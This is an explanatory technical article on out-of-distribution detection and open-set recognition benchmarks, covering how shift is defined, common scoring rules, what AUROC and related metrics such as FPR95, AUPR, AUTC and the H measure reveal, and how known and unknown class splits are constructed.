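# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks built on new classes: what AUROC gains on few-shot open-set tests do and do not show

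## What out-of-distribution detection is and what counts as new

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that come from a different source than the data a model learned from. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes. A detector adds a score for how familiar the input looks, so that a driving system can hand control back to the driver, or a diagnostic tool can pass an unusual scan to a doctor. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, many of which test only inputs from classes for which the model had no training examples.

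Suppose a network trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs is given a picture of an aeroplane. Both of its possible answers are wrong, but it may still return one with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this can happen because training favoured only the features that separate cats from dogs, and an aeroplane may have some of those features. A blurred photograph of a cat is also unlike the training photographs, but "cat" is still the correct answer and the network may well give it.

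The aeroplane is an example of semantic shift, a change in what the input is. The blurred cat is an example of covariate shift, a change in how the input looks while its correct label stays the same. If $x$ is the input and $y$ is its label, covariate shift changes $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs, but not $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Both shifts can occur together, as in a pencil sketch of an aeroplane.

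### Which inputs a detector should flag

Whether a detector should flag the blurred cat depends on what the detector is for. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes several definitions of OOD in the literature. Some early work counted every covariate-shifted image as OOD. Later work counted them all as in-distribution (ID), on the view that a classifier should handle such changes. Work on failure detection counts an image as OOD exactly when the model misclassifies it. Suppose the network labels the blurred cat "dog". Flagging it is a success if the aim is to catch any shift or any mistake, but a false alarm if the aim is to catch only new classes.

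The field mostly takes the last view. *ClusterMine* (2025) describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift. In some settings, though, that ideal looks wrong. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ink-free photographs to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, then treated photographs with ink on the skin as OOD. The ink doesn't change the lesion's diagnosis, but it makes the classifier less reliable, which in a clinic is reason enough not to use its prediction. A survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, accommodates both views by defining OOD inputs as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This definition acknowledges that what counts as OOD depends partly on the model's purpose, but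 it leaves the benchmark's designer to decide what the model should handle. The question remains open, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) still finds "a continuum of interpretations" of what OOD means.

Papers also disagree in substance about what semantic shift means. The simplest definition is based on labels. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues require that the training data and the shifted test data share no classes. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) applies the same idea to individual inputs, requiring that an input's true label not be among the training labels.

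Other papers define semantic shift as a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, also require $P(x)$ to stay fixed, while Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, allow it to change or stay fixed. The stricter definition fits the aeroplane example poorly, because if the training data held no aeroplanes, their arrival changes the distribution of inputs as well as the labels. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) instead defines semantic shift as a change in $P(y)$. That alone is too broad, because $P(y)$ also changes when an animal shelter starts taking in nine cats for every dog, even though no new class has appeared.

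Shifts can also be defined by what changes in the image. A shift is semantic if it changes the attributes that determine the label (wings instead of paws) and covariate if it changes only other attributes (lighting, blur). *ImageNet-OOD* uses the similar terms "label-altering" and "label-preserving" alongside the formal definition. Most people probably think of the distinction this way, but someone has to decide which attributes determine the label.

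From here on, semantic shift means unseen labels. This definition still leaves some cases unclear, because classes nest inside one another. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier with only two known classes, dog and vehicle, which may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat has a new label but falls well within the animal side of that boundary, so it could count as either an unknown class or a familiar kind of thing with an unfamiliar look. Under the definition used here, the answer depends only on the level of detail that the makers of the label list happened to choose.

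### Three neighbouring tasks

Several research communities work on versions of this problem under overlapping names. Comparing what the model receives, what it must return and what the test contains helps tell these versions apart.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must return | What the test contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | Labelled examples of several known classes | The right class for a known input, or a rejection | New examples of the known classes, plus unknown classes, usually from the same dataset |
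| OOD detection | Usually labelled examples of several known classes, sometimes with extra outlier data | A detection score, usually beside a working classifier | New inputs from the training source, plus inputs from other sources, usually with new classes |
| One-class anomaly detection | Examples of one "normal" class, without sub-classes | Normal or anomalous | Normal inputs, plus new classes or physical defects |

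A "not-hotdog" detector, an example from the 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues, does one-class anomaly detection. It treats hot dogs as normal and steaks and cats as anomalies, without distinguishing French hot dogs from American ones. Open-set recognition also requires the system to classify inputs from known classes. If those classes are cats and dogs, the system must reject an aeroplane and also tell a cat from a dog.

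The distinction between open-set recognition and OOD detection is much less clear. The same survey treats them as one problem for ordinary classification, but notes that by convention open-set work discourages extra training data and OOD detection covers more kinds of task, such as classifying images that have several labels. *3DOS*, a benchmark of three-dimensional shapes by Alliegro, Cappio Borlino and Tommasi, separates the two by output. In its account, OOD detection only has to reject inputs with any kind of shift, while open-set recognition must also name the class of known inputs. Whether a paper calls its task open-set recognition or OOD detection is therefore weak evidence about what its experiments measured.

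### From an image to a decision

The most common detectors reuse a trained classifier and need no training of their own. The classifier maps an input image $x$ to a representation $h(x)$, a vector that summarises the image. Its last layer turns this vector into logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one raw number for each of the $K$ known classes, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A scoring rule reduces the logits or the representation to a single detection score $s(x)$. If $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the detector accepts the input as known; otherwise it flags it as unknown. Engineers can set $\tau$ without any unknown inputs, for instance by choosing the value that accepts 95% of known ones. Most benchmarks avoid choosing $\tau$ by reporting AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank known inputs against unknown ones.

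Five scoring rules recur throughout the literature. In the form given here, a higher score always means a more familiar input. The oldest of them in this field is the maximum softmax probability:

$$s(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The intuition is that a familiar input produces one clear winner among the classes. The maximum logit drops the division:

$$s(x) = \max_c f_c(x)$$

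It measures how strong the evidence for the best class is, regardless of its rivals. The energy score pools the evidence for all classes:

$$s(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

Strictly, this is the negative of the energy, with the formula's temperature setting at one.

These rules can disagree about how familiar an image is. Suppose one image has logits of 10 for cat and 2 for dog, and another has 3 and −5. The gap is 8 in both cases, so both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.9997. But their maximum logits are 10 and 3, and their energy scores are almost the same as those two numbers. A photograph of a cat and a dog side by side might have logits of 9 and 9, which give an energy score of about 9.7. Its maximum softmax probability is only 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes, even though both animals are known, because softmax measures doubt about which known class to choose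 rather than unfamiliarity.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the rule, gives a real example of such a pair. Its network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A known image from CIFAR-10 had a softmax score of 1.0 and an unknown image from a dataset of house numbers had 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Averaged over six unknown datasets, the share of unknown images accepted as known at the 95% threshold fell from 51.04% with softmax to 33.01% with energy. On images of textures, however, softmax had the better AUROC, 88.50% against 85.22%. Some classes get larger raw logits on known data whether or not the evidence for a particular input is stronger. *TriScore* (2026) tries to correct for this by subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy.

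The remaining two rules skip the logits and measure distances between representations. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which in its basic form is

$$s(x) = -\min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean representation of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how much representations vary in each direction. The score is high when the input lies near the centre of some class, and differences count for less in directions where known inputs vary a lot. A difference of two units adds 4 to the squared distance in a direction with a standard deviation of one, but only 0.25 where the standard deviation is four. This can hide the very difference that makes an input new. Anthony and colleagues suggest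 this as an explanation for a result in their skin-lesion experiments, where the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, even though red ink resembles the lesions.

The nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption that a class clusters around one centre:

$$s(x) = -\min_j \,\lVert h(x) - h(x_j) \rVert$$

where the $x_j$ are the stored training examples. A familiar input should have at least one close relative among them. On the synthetic shapes in *3DOS*, Alliegro and colleagues found that Euclidean distance to the training examples gave an average AUROC of 89.1% with one network design and 88.6% with another; the maximum softmax probability gave 85.2% and 81.3%. Which rule wins varies with the data and the network, and every one of them depends on what the network learned to represent, the dependence behind the charge by Li and colleagues that such methods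 answer the wrong question.

In a few-shot test, the detector gets only a handful of labelled examples of each known class, called the support set, and is then tested on further inputs, called the query set. A network cannot learn much about images from so few examples alone, so the method relies on a representation the network learned beforehand from other data.

### How the benchmark traditions grew apart

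The idea of refusing doubtful inputs is old, but in the 2010s researchers recognised that "uncertain is not unknown", as the survey *Learning and the Unknown* puts it. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, observed that almost all experiments in computer vision had been closed-set, with every test class present in training, and gave the first formal definition of the open-set problem. They illustrated it with a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary. Everything on the dog side gets the label "dog", however far away it is, including a raccoon that lands there. They proposed penalising "open space risk", the fraction of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog, and balancing this penalty against ordinary training error.

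They also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

The target classes are those the system must identify. If a system is trained on six digits, must identify those same six, and is tested on all ten, openness is about 13%. Openness is zero if every test class is known.

Research on OOD detection began with a different worry, that neural networks fail silently. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set two tasks, detecting a classifier's errors and detecting inputs from another distribution, and tested the maximum softmax probability on both. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, so the absolute number was misleading. But real digits tended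 to get even higher confidence, so ranking inputs by confidence still helped tell digits from noise, with an AUROC of 90%.

The unknown images came mostly from other datasets. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on outdoor and indoor scenes, with an AUROC of 95%. Some text tests also held out topics from a single collection. With fifteen newsgroups as known classes and five as unknown, AUROC was 75%. The paper therefore used both ways of building a test, but the results come from different networks and different kinds of data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the split.

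Afterwards, OOD researchers kept to testing with one dataset as known and others as unknown, while open-set researchers divided the classes of a single dataset. As late as 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* noted that the fields had studied closely related problems independently. Wang and colleagues later ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The maximum logit and energy were among the most reliable scores.

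Large pretrained models then made the boundary even less clear. CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, can classify pictures into any classes a user names, without the user supplying any training images. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that "unknown" now has to mean "outside the user's list". If the list has only "cat" and "dog", an aeroplane is an unknown class, even if CLIP's training data contained thousands of images of aeroplanes.

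Researchers moved from far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from the known classes, to near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble them, because far-OOD inputs had become too easy to tell apart. They created near-OOD tests by dividing up the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, much as open-set researchers had always done. The Semantic Shift Benchmark, which came from open-set work, also draws its unknown classes from the wider ImageNet collection. Miyai and colleagues found no open-set papers using vision-language models at the leading conferences and journals up to June 2024, and concluded that OOD detection had absorbed the open-set field. A new result reported as OOD detection may therefore come from a test built like an open-set test.

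## What the area under the ROC curve measures

Papers from both traditions report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Statisticians usually call it AUC. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed how OOD researchers score their detectors and found that every paper they reviewed reported AUROC.

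### Building the curve by hand

Suppose a detector gives three known images the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three unknown images the scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. We start with the threshold above 0.9, where the detector rejects everything, and lower it past one score at a time. At each threshold, we record the share of unknowns the detector accepts, $A_U$, and the share of knowns it accepts, $A_K$.

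| Threshold | Unknowns accepted ($A_U$) | Knowns accepted ($A_K$) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.7 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve joins these points, with $A_U$ on the horizontal axis and $A_K$ on the vertical. Here its height is 2/3 across the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 across the rest, so the area under it is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9, or 0.889.

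Counting pairs gives the same answer. Three knowns and three unknowns make nine pairs, and the known image has the higher score in all of them except one, the known at 0.6 against the unknown at 0.7. In general,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_K > s_U) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_K = s_U)$$

where $s_K$ is the score of a random known input and $s_U$ that of a random unknown one. The second term covers ties. If the weakest known image had scored 0.7 instead of 0.6, it would have tied with the best unknown, and AUROC would have been 8.5/9, or 0.944. On the plot, a tie turns a step into a diagonal.

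Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank unknown inputs as more familiar than known ones, which can happen even when the underlying classifier is very accurate on known classes. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, built a toy dataset in which a linear classifier labelled every known test point correctly. The unknown points lay far from the boundary between the two known classes, so the classifier was more confident about them than about the known points. With the maximum softmax probability as the detection score, AUROC was 0.

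### From AUROC to errors at one threshold

A detector in use has one threshold, and an AUROC of 0.90 doesn't reveal how many unknowns get past it. Getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common choice is that known and unknown scores both follow normal distributions with the same variance and different means. FPR95, the share of unknowns accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of knowns, is then

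$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi\left(1.645 - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an FPR95 of about 43%, and 0.92 to about 37%. So a detector that many readers would call good still lets through more than four in ten unknowns, and a gain of two points removes about six of every hundred.

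Real scores needn't be normally distributed, but the formula can still come close. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors trained on CIFAR-10 against three sets of unknown images. ODIN adjusts the input and the softmax before taking the maximum probability, and SNGP uses a network designed to preserve distances between inputs. In five of the six cases, the share of unknowns accepted is within about half a percentage point of what the formula gives from the published AUROC. The exception is ODIN on house numbers, where the AUROC was 89.90%. The formula gives a share of 44%, but ODIN accepted 50.92% of the unknowns.

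AUROC also doesn't account for how common unknowns are. It compares one known with one unknown, however rare unknowns may be, while the person who answers the alarms has to deal with the actual mixture. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unknown, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 and normal scores as above uses a threshold that rejects 5% of knowns. It catches about 57 of the 100 unknowns but also rejects 495 of the 9,900 knowns, so only about 10% of its alarms are right. With an AUROC of 0.92, it catches about 63 unknowns, and about 11% of its alarms are right. If half of the inputs were unknown, about 92% of the alarms from the detector with the lower AUROC would be right. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detecting OOD data in graphs, warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. AUROC itself doesn't rise when unknowns become rarer, but a detector with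 the same AUROC becomes less useful.

A stricter threshold makes a larger share of alarms correct but misses more unknowns. If the same detector rejects only 1% of knowns, it raises 99 false alarms and catches about 30 unknowns, so roughly 23% of alarms are correct. The looser threshold catches about 26 more unknowns but raises 396 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing an unknown is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true when the unknown is an unfamiliar type of tumour, but probably isn't when the detector is sorting a photo album. Both thresholds lie on the same ROC curve, so AUROC is 0.90 whichever is used.

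### Two curves with the same area

AUROC is also the average share of unknowns that the detector rejects, with equal weight on every share of knowns it might accept, from none to all. Half of that weight falls on thresholds that reject more than half of the knowns, where hardly anyone would run a detector.

The equal weighting matters when two ROC curves cross. For example, detector A might give half of the unknowns lower scores than any known, but score the other half no differently from knowns. Its curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then runs flat. Detector B might give half of the knowns higher scores than any unknown, and score the other half no differently from unknowns. Its curve rises vertically to (0, 0.5) and then runs straight to (1, 1). Both areas are 0.75, and the curves cross where the detectors accept a third of the unknowns and two thirds of the knowns.

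At a threshold that accepts 95% of knowns, A accepts 47.5% of unknowns and B accepts 90%. A is therefore the better choice for a hospital that wants to keep its diagnostic tool running for ordinary patients. But if a detector must accept no more than 5% of unknowns, B is better, because it accepts 52.5% of knowns while A accepts only 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, so AUROC can't show which one is better for either use.

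The ROC curves of the detectors that papers compare probably cross often, because a method that improves slightly on another tends to have a similar curve. Hand (2009) makes this argument for classifiers in general in *Measuring classifier performance*, and cites an earlier comparison in which one classifier's curve was at least as high as all the others throughout on only one of ten datasets.

### Measures that researchers report beside it

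Most papers report at least one other metric alongside AUROC. Some of these metrics depend on the mix of inputs in the test, or on which class the researchers count as "positive". Switching the positive class doesn't change AUROC as long as the direction of the score is also reversed.

| Measure | What it records | Does the share of unknowns in the test affect it? | Does the choice of positive class affect it? |
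|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often a known outranks an unknown | No | No |
| FPR95 | Unknowns accepted when the detector accepts 95% of knowns | No | Yes |
| AUPR | Area under the curve of precision against recall | Yes | Yes |
| Area under the open-set classification rate curve | Knowns both accepted and correctly classified, against unknowns accepted | No | No, the definition fixes the roles |

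FPR95 causes the most confusion because two measures share the name. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, uses the definition in the table. *What Information Matters?* sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unknowns, then counts the knowns it wrongly flags. Tajwar and colleagues report this second measure as FNR@95 and point out that an earlier paper called it FPR@95. The two measures give the same number if the scores are normal with equal variance. But the first gives 47.5% for detector A and 90% for detector B, while the second gives 90% for A and 47.5% for B.

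Readers can't always tell how a paper computes FPR@95 from which class it treats as positive, so they have to find the paper's definition of the measure. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, counts OOD samples as positive but sets its FPR@95 threshold on 95% of the ID data.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, was meant for cases where one class is rare. If unknowns are the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are unknown, and recall is the share of unknowns that the detector flags. In the six-image example, AUPR is 0.917 whichever class is positive, computed as average precision, the mean of the precision values at each newly found positive. If every known image is replaced by ten copies, AUROC stays at 0.889 because the same proportion of pairs is in the right order. With unknowns as positive, AUPR drops to 0.744, because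 the detector now flags ten knowns before it reaches the third unknown. With knowns as positive, it rises to 0.989. An AUPR from a test with equal numbers of knowns and unknowns therefore predicts little about a setting where 1% of inputs are unknown. The graph survey reports AUPR separately for each share of OOD inputs.

None of these three measures registers whether the detector's classifier names known inputs correctly. Open-set researchers therefore use the correct classification rate, which van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, write in essence as

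$$\text{CCR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{knowns with } s \ge \tau \text{ and the right class}}{\text{all knowns}}$$

The open-set classification rate curve plots this rate against $A_U$ as the threshold moves. If the classifier mislabels the known image with the score 0.9, the area under this curve is 5/9, or 0.556. If it mislabels the one with 0.6 instead, the area is 6/9, or 0.667, because an error reduces the area less when the image has a lower score. AUROC is 0.889 in both cases. The area under the new curve can't exceed closed-set accuracy, so it may rise merely because the classifier improved. Van den Bergh and colleagues report this area together with AUROC and closed-set accuracy, which are easier to interpret.

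In one of their experiments, AUROC alone would have been misleading. They trained networks on handwritten digits and used the letters a to m as examples of inputs to reject. Some letters, such as "i" and "l", look much like the digit 1. Two of the training methods push the representations of inputs to reject towards zero, and they did the same to the 1s. At the working threshold, the networks accepted and correctly classified between 58.1% and 88.7% of 1s, depending on the method and the scoring rule, but over 96.7% of digits other than 1 and 9. On harder tests with ImageNet photographs, the same two methods kept a high AUROC with the maximum softmax probability but lost accuracy on some known classes.

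### How far apart the scores are

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that AUROC doesn't measure the distance between scores. They simulated nine detectors in three groups, with the same AUROC within each group. One detector with perfect AUROC left a wide gap between the scores of known and unknown examples, so any threshold in the gap would separate them. Another, also with perfect AUROC, left almost no gap, so a slight change in the threshold would cause many errors.

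They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1, and averages the two kinds of error over every threshold in that range:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \big(1 - A_K(\tau)\big)\,d\tau + \int_0^1 A_U(\tau)\,d\tau\right)$$

Lower is better. One simulated detector with an AUROC above 95% had the worst AUTC of the nine.

The first integral equals one minus the mean score of the knowns, and the second equals the mean score of the unknowns. AUTC is therefore (1 − d)/2, where d is the mean known score minus the mean unknown score. Stretching the scores can lower AUTC without improving any decision. If every known scores 0.6 and every unknown 0.4, AUTC is 0.4. Moving the scores to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.1, although a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly in both cases. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this sensitivity among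 the measure's limits, along with the equal weight it gives to both kinds of error.

In the paper's own results on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, AUTC and AUROC rank two detectors differently. SNGP had the better AUTC, at 26.42% against 33.57% for ODIN (lower is better), but ODIN had the higher AUROC, at 99.11% against 97.38%. With thresholds that rejected 5% of known images, ODIN accepted 4.30% of the unknowns and SNGP accepted 14.11%, so the detector with the higher AUROC made fewer errors there. The paper leaves to future research whether well-separated scores make a detector more robust in use.

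### The argument about costs

Hand's objection goes deeper than crossing curves. Let $c$ be the cost of accepting an unknown, as a share of the combined cost of one such error and one false alarm, so that $c = 0.5$ means the two are equally bad. If $\pi_U$ and $\pi_K$ are the shares of unknown and known inputs, the loss at threshold $\tau$ is

$$c\,\pi_U A_U(\tau) + (1-c)\,\pi_K\big(1 - A_K(\tau)\big)$$

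For each value of $c$, some threshold minimizes this loss. Someone who doesn't know $c$ can average the minimum loss over a range of plausible values, weighting each value by how likely it seems. Hand proved that for one particular choice of weights and a concave ROC curve, this average equals $2\pi_K\pi_U(1 - \text{AUROC})$. Ranking detectors by AUROC is then the same as ranking them by that average loss.

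The weights depend on the distribution of the detector's own scores, so they differ from one detector to the next, even though how bad it is to miss an unfamiliar disease depends on the disease and the patient. Hand gives two curves that both have an area of 0.75. For one, AUROC implies a probability of about 0.7 that the two errors are equally serious, and for the other it implies a probability of zero. Hand compares this use of different weights to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and then comparing the numbers.

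Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses one fixed distribution of costs for every classifier. The default is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, which peaks at equal costs and falls towards the extremes. H is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. The two curves with equal area have H values of 0.293 and 0.288, so they remain nearly tied under the corrected weights. In an example with real bank customers, AUC and H rank two classifiers in opposite orders. One had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and the other had an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. Both classifiers were so weak that the example shows little except that such reversals occur. The default distribution also suits a detector of rare and dangerous inputs poorly, because the costs there are far from equal, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) revised it.

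Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that AUC is plainly coherent as a measure of ranking, since the chance that one random input outranks another involves no costs at all. They also challenged Hand's assumption that users always find the best threshold. Suppose instead that a user picks an input at random and takes its score as the threshold. If every balance between the two errors, allowing for both cost and class share, is equally likely, the expected loss is

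$$\frac{1 - \text{AUROC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

The weights are now the same for every detector, which answers the objection that AUROC is incoherent. However, this interpretation assumes that the user picks a threshold at random, which no engineer would want to do. Under that assumption, raising AUROC from 0.90 to 0.92 lowers the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.29, and even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25, because a random threshold often fails to separate the two classes.

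The practical defence of AUROC seems stronger. Benchmark builders can't know how serious each kind of error will be for later users, and any fixed threshold would favour the methods that do well at that threshold. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) gives this as a reason for using AUROC, which is also the standard measure on the leaderboard of OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark collection. Two laboratories with the same scores will get the same AUROC, which Hand grants is an advantage. And if one detector's curve is above another's everywhere, that detector has the larger area and is better however the errors are weighted and whatever the share of unknowns. The defence fails only when the curves cross, and a reader can't tell from the two AUROC values alone whether they do.

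Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later argued that the choice of measure should depend on how someone will choose the threshold and what they know about costs. By that reasoning, an engineer who plans to accept 95% of known inputs should look first at the version of FPR95 computed at that acceptance rate.

### Thresholds that an engineer could actually set

A paper can report an error rate at a threshold that nobody could have chosen in advance. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) sets its threshold so that the detector correctly flags a large share, such as 95%, of the OOD test data, which an engineer doesn't have before the unknown inputs arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold on known data or a separate set of unknowns, then using it for every test set. Their ODIN results show why, since the threshold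 that accepted 4.30% of Tiny ImageNet images as known accepted 50.92% of house-number images. A second threshold, tuned on CIFAR-100 images, cut the latter figure to 17.00% but raised the share of known images rejected from 5% to 19.56%. The error rate at a fixed threshold also varies between the small tasks of a few-shot test, and an average over datasets can hide this variation.

Some open-set researchers now use a score that depends on choosing a threshold. In 2024, Cruz and colleagues proposed operational open-set accuracy, which measures accuracy on known and unknown inputs together at a threshold chosen on validation data. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) made it their main measure in *COSTARR* and moved AUROC to the supplement. Van den Bergh and colleagues also rely on operational open-set accuracy, along with the area under the open-set classification rate curve.

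Researchers working on related detection problems have adopted similar rules. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) chooses one threshold per detector by balanced accuracy on validation data, then keeps it for texts from other sources. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which studies how to detect prompts written to subvert a language model, also fixes thresholds on validation data and reports how many attacks each detector catches at low false-alarm rates. The detectors with the best overall rankings did not always catch the most attacks at those rates, as expected when ROC curves cross.

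*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on agents trained by reinforcement learning, where an anomaly begins partway through a run. For some anomalies, a detector separated normal from anomalous moments well, but its score took too long to cross the detection threshold. The best detector then depends on whether detectors are compared by AUROC, false-alarm rate or delay, and the paper recommends deciding which measure matters most before choosing a detector.

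*SABRE* (2026) questions whether engineers should choose the detector in advance. It uses a small labelled sample from the deployment setting to judge which scoring rules are reliable there, much as engineers already use such samples to set thresholds. The method needs only a handful of examples, but someone must collect and label them, and they may well include none of the unknown classes that appear later.

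## How open-set benchmarks divide classes into known and unknown

The choice of which classes to withhold from training in an open-set test can change AUROC more than the choice of detector does. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs will probably reject an aeroplane more reliably than a fox.

### The standard splits

For several years, most open-set papers used the same six tests, which go back to a 2018 paper by Neal and colleagues. MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes, six known and four unknown. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 take four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, 20 known and 180 unknown.

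Each test has five random splits. Researchers train a separate network on each split and average the five AUROCs. The table lists each test's openness, calculated with the formula by Scheirer and colleagues, and the AUROC that Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) obtained with the maximum logit in *Open-Set Recognition*.

| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
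| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 13% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | 6 | 4 | 13% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 63% | 96.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57% | 83.0% |

Openness predicts difficulty poorly across these six benchmarks. CIFAR+50 is the most open, yet its AUROC is higher than that of plain CIFAR-10, which is among the least open. Five of the six AUROCs are above 93%, so only TinyImageNet leaves much room for a new method to improve.

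On TinyImageNet, results also depend a good deal on which classes are drawn as known. For the four methods that Vaze and colleagues examined, the standard deviation of AUROC across the five splits ranged from 1.4 to 3.0 points. Averaging over the splits reduces this variation, but two papers that drew their own splits could still differ by a point because of the splits alone.

### New classes or new image statistics

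In one version of CIFAR+10, the known classes are aeroplane, car, ship and truck, and the unknown classes include bee, porcupine and baby. A photo of a bee on a flower differs from one of a truck on a road in colour, texture and background as well as in class. A detector could therefore achieve the same high AUROC by responding to these low-level statistics as by responding to the new class.

With only a few known classes, it is also unclear what would make a class new, as with the cat shown to a dog-and-vehicle classifier. Vaze and colleagues point out that this is much less ambiguous for a network trained on a hundred bird species, because its labels plainly record species. Their workshop abstract from the same year, *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, adds that "unseen" images for a cats-and-dogs model could be birds or random noise, and that most benchmarks leave this unspecified.

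The objection shows that a detector could succeed on the older splits for the wrong reason, but not that detectors actually do. A result from a network trained on CIFAR-100 also complicates the objection. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 73.5% against random noise and 77.7% against photographs from CIFAR-10, so the noise was harder to detect even though its statistics are far stranger than those of any photograph. Unusual statistics can evidently push a score in either direction, so a split that contains them may favour one detector and penalise another.

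### How the Semantic Shift Benchmark grades unknown classes

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to give "new" a clear definition. It has an ImageNet test and three tests on fine-grained datasets. In each fine-grained dataset, the classes are all types of one thing (birds, cars or aircraft).

The ImageNet test starts from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the usual training set, and treats all of them as known. The candidates for unknown classes are the remaining classes of ImageNet-21K-P, a tidied version of the full collection with about 11,000. Both label lists come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, so that "elephant" lies below "placental", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". For each candidate $u$, the designers counted the steps along the tree to every known class $k$ and added them up:

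$$D(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(u,k)$$

They then sorted the candidates by $D$ and selected 1,000 distant classes as the easy split and 1,000 close ones as the hard split.

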